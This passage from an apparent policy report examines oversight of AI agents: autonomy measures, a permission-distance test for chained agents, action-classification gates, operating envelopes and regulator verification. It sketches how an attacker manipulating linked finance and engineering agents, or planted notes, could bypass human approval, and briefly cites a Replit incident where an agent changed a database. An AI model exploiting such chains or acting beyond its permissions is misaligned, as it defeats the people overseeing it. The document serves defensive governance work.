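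They propose measuring three dimensions continuously: decision authority (who makes the decision), process autonomy (how independently the system works) and accountability (who answers for the result). Oversight would change when a measurement crossed a threshold. The hospital could track how often doctors override the system and strengthen its review process if the rate fell too low. Regulators could also move the thresholds as evidence accumulated, much as lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale and adjust the cut-off for a loan as the economy changes.

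One objection to relying on continuous measurement is that legal duties need thresholds, because a company has to know whether it must register an agent or pay for an audit. Engin and Hand accept this and describe categories as essential for decisions. They reply that companies could be certain about the process, because they would know the measurements, the current thresholds and the procedure for changing them. They also suggest using the risk tiers of the EU AI Act as a fixed baseline, with continuous measurement to adjust oversight within each tier.

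That compromise is sensible, but it removes much of the flexibility that distinguishes the proposal. A company planning a two-year project needs to know which duties will apply when it finishes, not only how regulators will decide. Engin and Hand themselves warn that changing thresholds too often would create confusion.

Measurement is the larger difficulty, and researchers still need to develop and validate the measures. If doctors override a system less often, the system may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped paying attention. Lenders can check their credit scores against how many borrowers default, but nobody has comparable data on how often different kinds of agent cause harm. The three dimensions also don't directly measure what an agent can damage, so continuous tracking would need to include its privileges and blast radius.

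### When two acceptable agents combine

Agents can form a dangerous combination even if nobody has split one agent into several to lower its tier. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives the example of a fictional company where a finance agent can record wire transfers and put approvals in a signing queue. An engineering agent reads that queue and can open a confidential release manifest with an approval from it. The finance agent can't read the manifest and the engineering agent can't approve its own access, but an attacker who manipulated both might obtain the manifest without any person's approval.

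Parisel first measures how widely each agent's permissions spread across the company:

distance between two resources = sensitivity multiplier × 2<sup>−(2D + 1)</sup>

D is the depth, in the company's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources. The multiplier runs from 1 to 2 and is 1.75 here. The finance agent's resources are both in the finance department, at depth 2, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.05. The engineering agent's resources are in different departments of one division, at depth 1, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. The company's limit for one agent is 0.5, so both agents comply. Pooling their permissions gives a maximum distance of 0.22, which also complies.

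A separate test detects the problem. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the permissions involved are far enough apart and either the first can write something the second reads or the two can message each other. It then checks whether arrows connect an agent that controls an approval with an agent whose access depends on that approval. The finance and engineering agents fail the test because they are connected in this way.

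The result depends heavily on the chosen threshold. In the example, the distance that creates the arrow equals the threshold, so a slightly higher threshold would remove the warning. The method also ignores the order and timing of actions, and treats reading a resource and deleting it as zero distance apart. Parisel presents the method as a way to find configurations that need review. The example doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise in a real company.

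ARC's rule assigns a group of agents the highest tier of any member, which works when one member is dangerous alone. If a note-taking agent can send instructions to the overnight coding agent, someone who manipulates the notes may be able to reach production, so the note-taker should get strict oversight too. But if the finance and engineering agents are both medium risk, the rule rates the pair medium risk and misses any extra risk that comes from combining them.

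When two agents can message each other, the assessor has to score them again as if they were a single agent, based on what someone could do with all of their permissions combined. Taking the higher of their separate scores would not help, because one of the agents already had that score. Scoring agents together can overcorrect in a company where every agent can message every other, since all of them could end up in one high-risk group. The company would then need to restrict the connections before the tiers could distinguish between agents.

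### Classifying actions and authorising an envelope

Huang and Zhou describe a gate that classifies an agent's actions, much as Hacker and Holweg's traffic lights classify tasks. It considers an action's impact and reversibility, then blocks prohibited actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. For the coding agent, the rules might look like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
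| --- | --- | --- |
| Low impact | edit a file in the sandbox: allow | send a colleague a test report: allow |
| High impact | change a production setting with a tested rollback: ask a person | delete the production database: block |

This approach handles new tools well, because an action that no rule covers goes to a person by default. But each new tool can add to the approval requests reviewers have to read. Huang and Zhou note that coarse categories block safe actions, while very detailed ones are hard to maintain.

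The labels can also be wrong about an action's effects. In the rebuilt Replit incident, a gate would probably have allowed the test run as routine unless it had information about which database the tests would change.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) applies a similar principle to certification. Its standard becomes stricter when an agent moves from processing information to taking actions, and stricter still when those actions are irreversible, financially significant or capable of harming third parties.

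*AI-GRACE* sets the level of independence separately for each action within an agent's operating envelope. In its example, a fictional bank's assistant can look up accounts without asking but needs the customer's approval for every payment. Each approval applies to an exact payee, amount and date, so the payment system rejects the payment if the assistant changes the payee afterwards.

An envelope also makes partial reassessment easier. If the bank adds a new source of bills, it must repeat the security, privacy and accuracy checks, but it can reuse its evidence about payment approvals if the payment process hasn't changed. The bank may narrow the envelope as soon as a problem appears, but widening it requires a new decision. This is a good default because a mistaken restriction usually does less harm than a mistaken permission. *AI-GRACE* has not been tested empirically, so nobody knows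 whether organisations using it make better decisions.

### What a regulator could verify

| Approach | What a regulator could check | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-declaration | whether the operator's claims match its logs and permissions | facts that the operator left out |
| Code inspection | tools, containers and approval settings in the code | credentials, later changes, or whether the operator runs that code |
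| Autonomy certificate | the issuer's tests, and whether the model, tools and environment still match | behaviour that the tests didn't cover |
| Enforced limits | whether prohibited actions fail when a tester attempts them | limits that are too broad, or another route to the same resource |
| Continuous dimensions | whether a measurement has crossed a published threshold | what the measurement means |
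| Action classes and envelopes | whether logged actions stayed within the rules | wrong labels, or harm from a combination of permitted actions |

Attempting a prohibited action is the most direct of these checks, because the result doesn't depend on the operator's description. A tester can use the overnight agent's credentials to try to delete a record from a disposable copy of the database that has the same access rules. A refusal is good evidence that those credentials don't allow deletion, though the tester still has to look for other credentials the agent could use.

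Regulators also need a mandate to ask firms how they classify their agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* reports that guidance issued by the US federal banking agencies in April 2026 leaves generative and agentic AI outside the scope of model risk management. The paper, whose authors include a former acting head of one of those agencies, argues that examiners and banks lack a shared vocabulary for discussing agents.

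Random checks can reveal how common misclassification is without catching most of it. If operators have declared the wrong tier for 50 of 1,000 agents, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 50, but each has only a 6% chance of being sampled. At that rate, deterring an operator who saves $90,000 by relabelling an agent would take a $1.5 million penalty. If operators had to supply each agent's permissions in a standard machine-readable form, a regulator could check the permissions of all 1,000 agents against their declared tiers and manually test only those whose records looked wrong.
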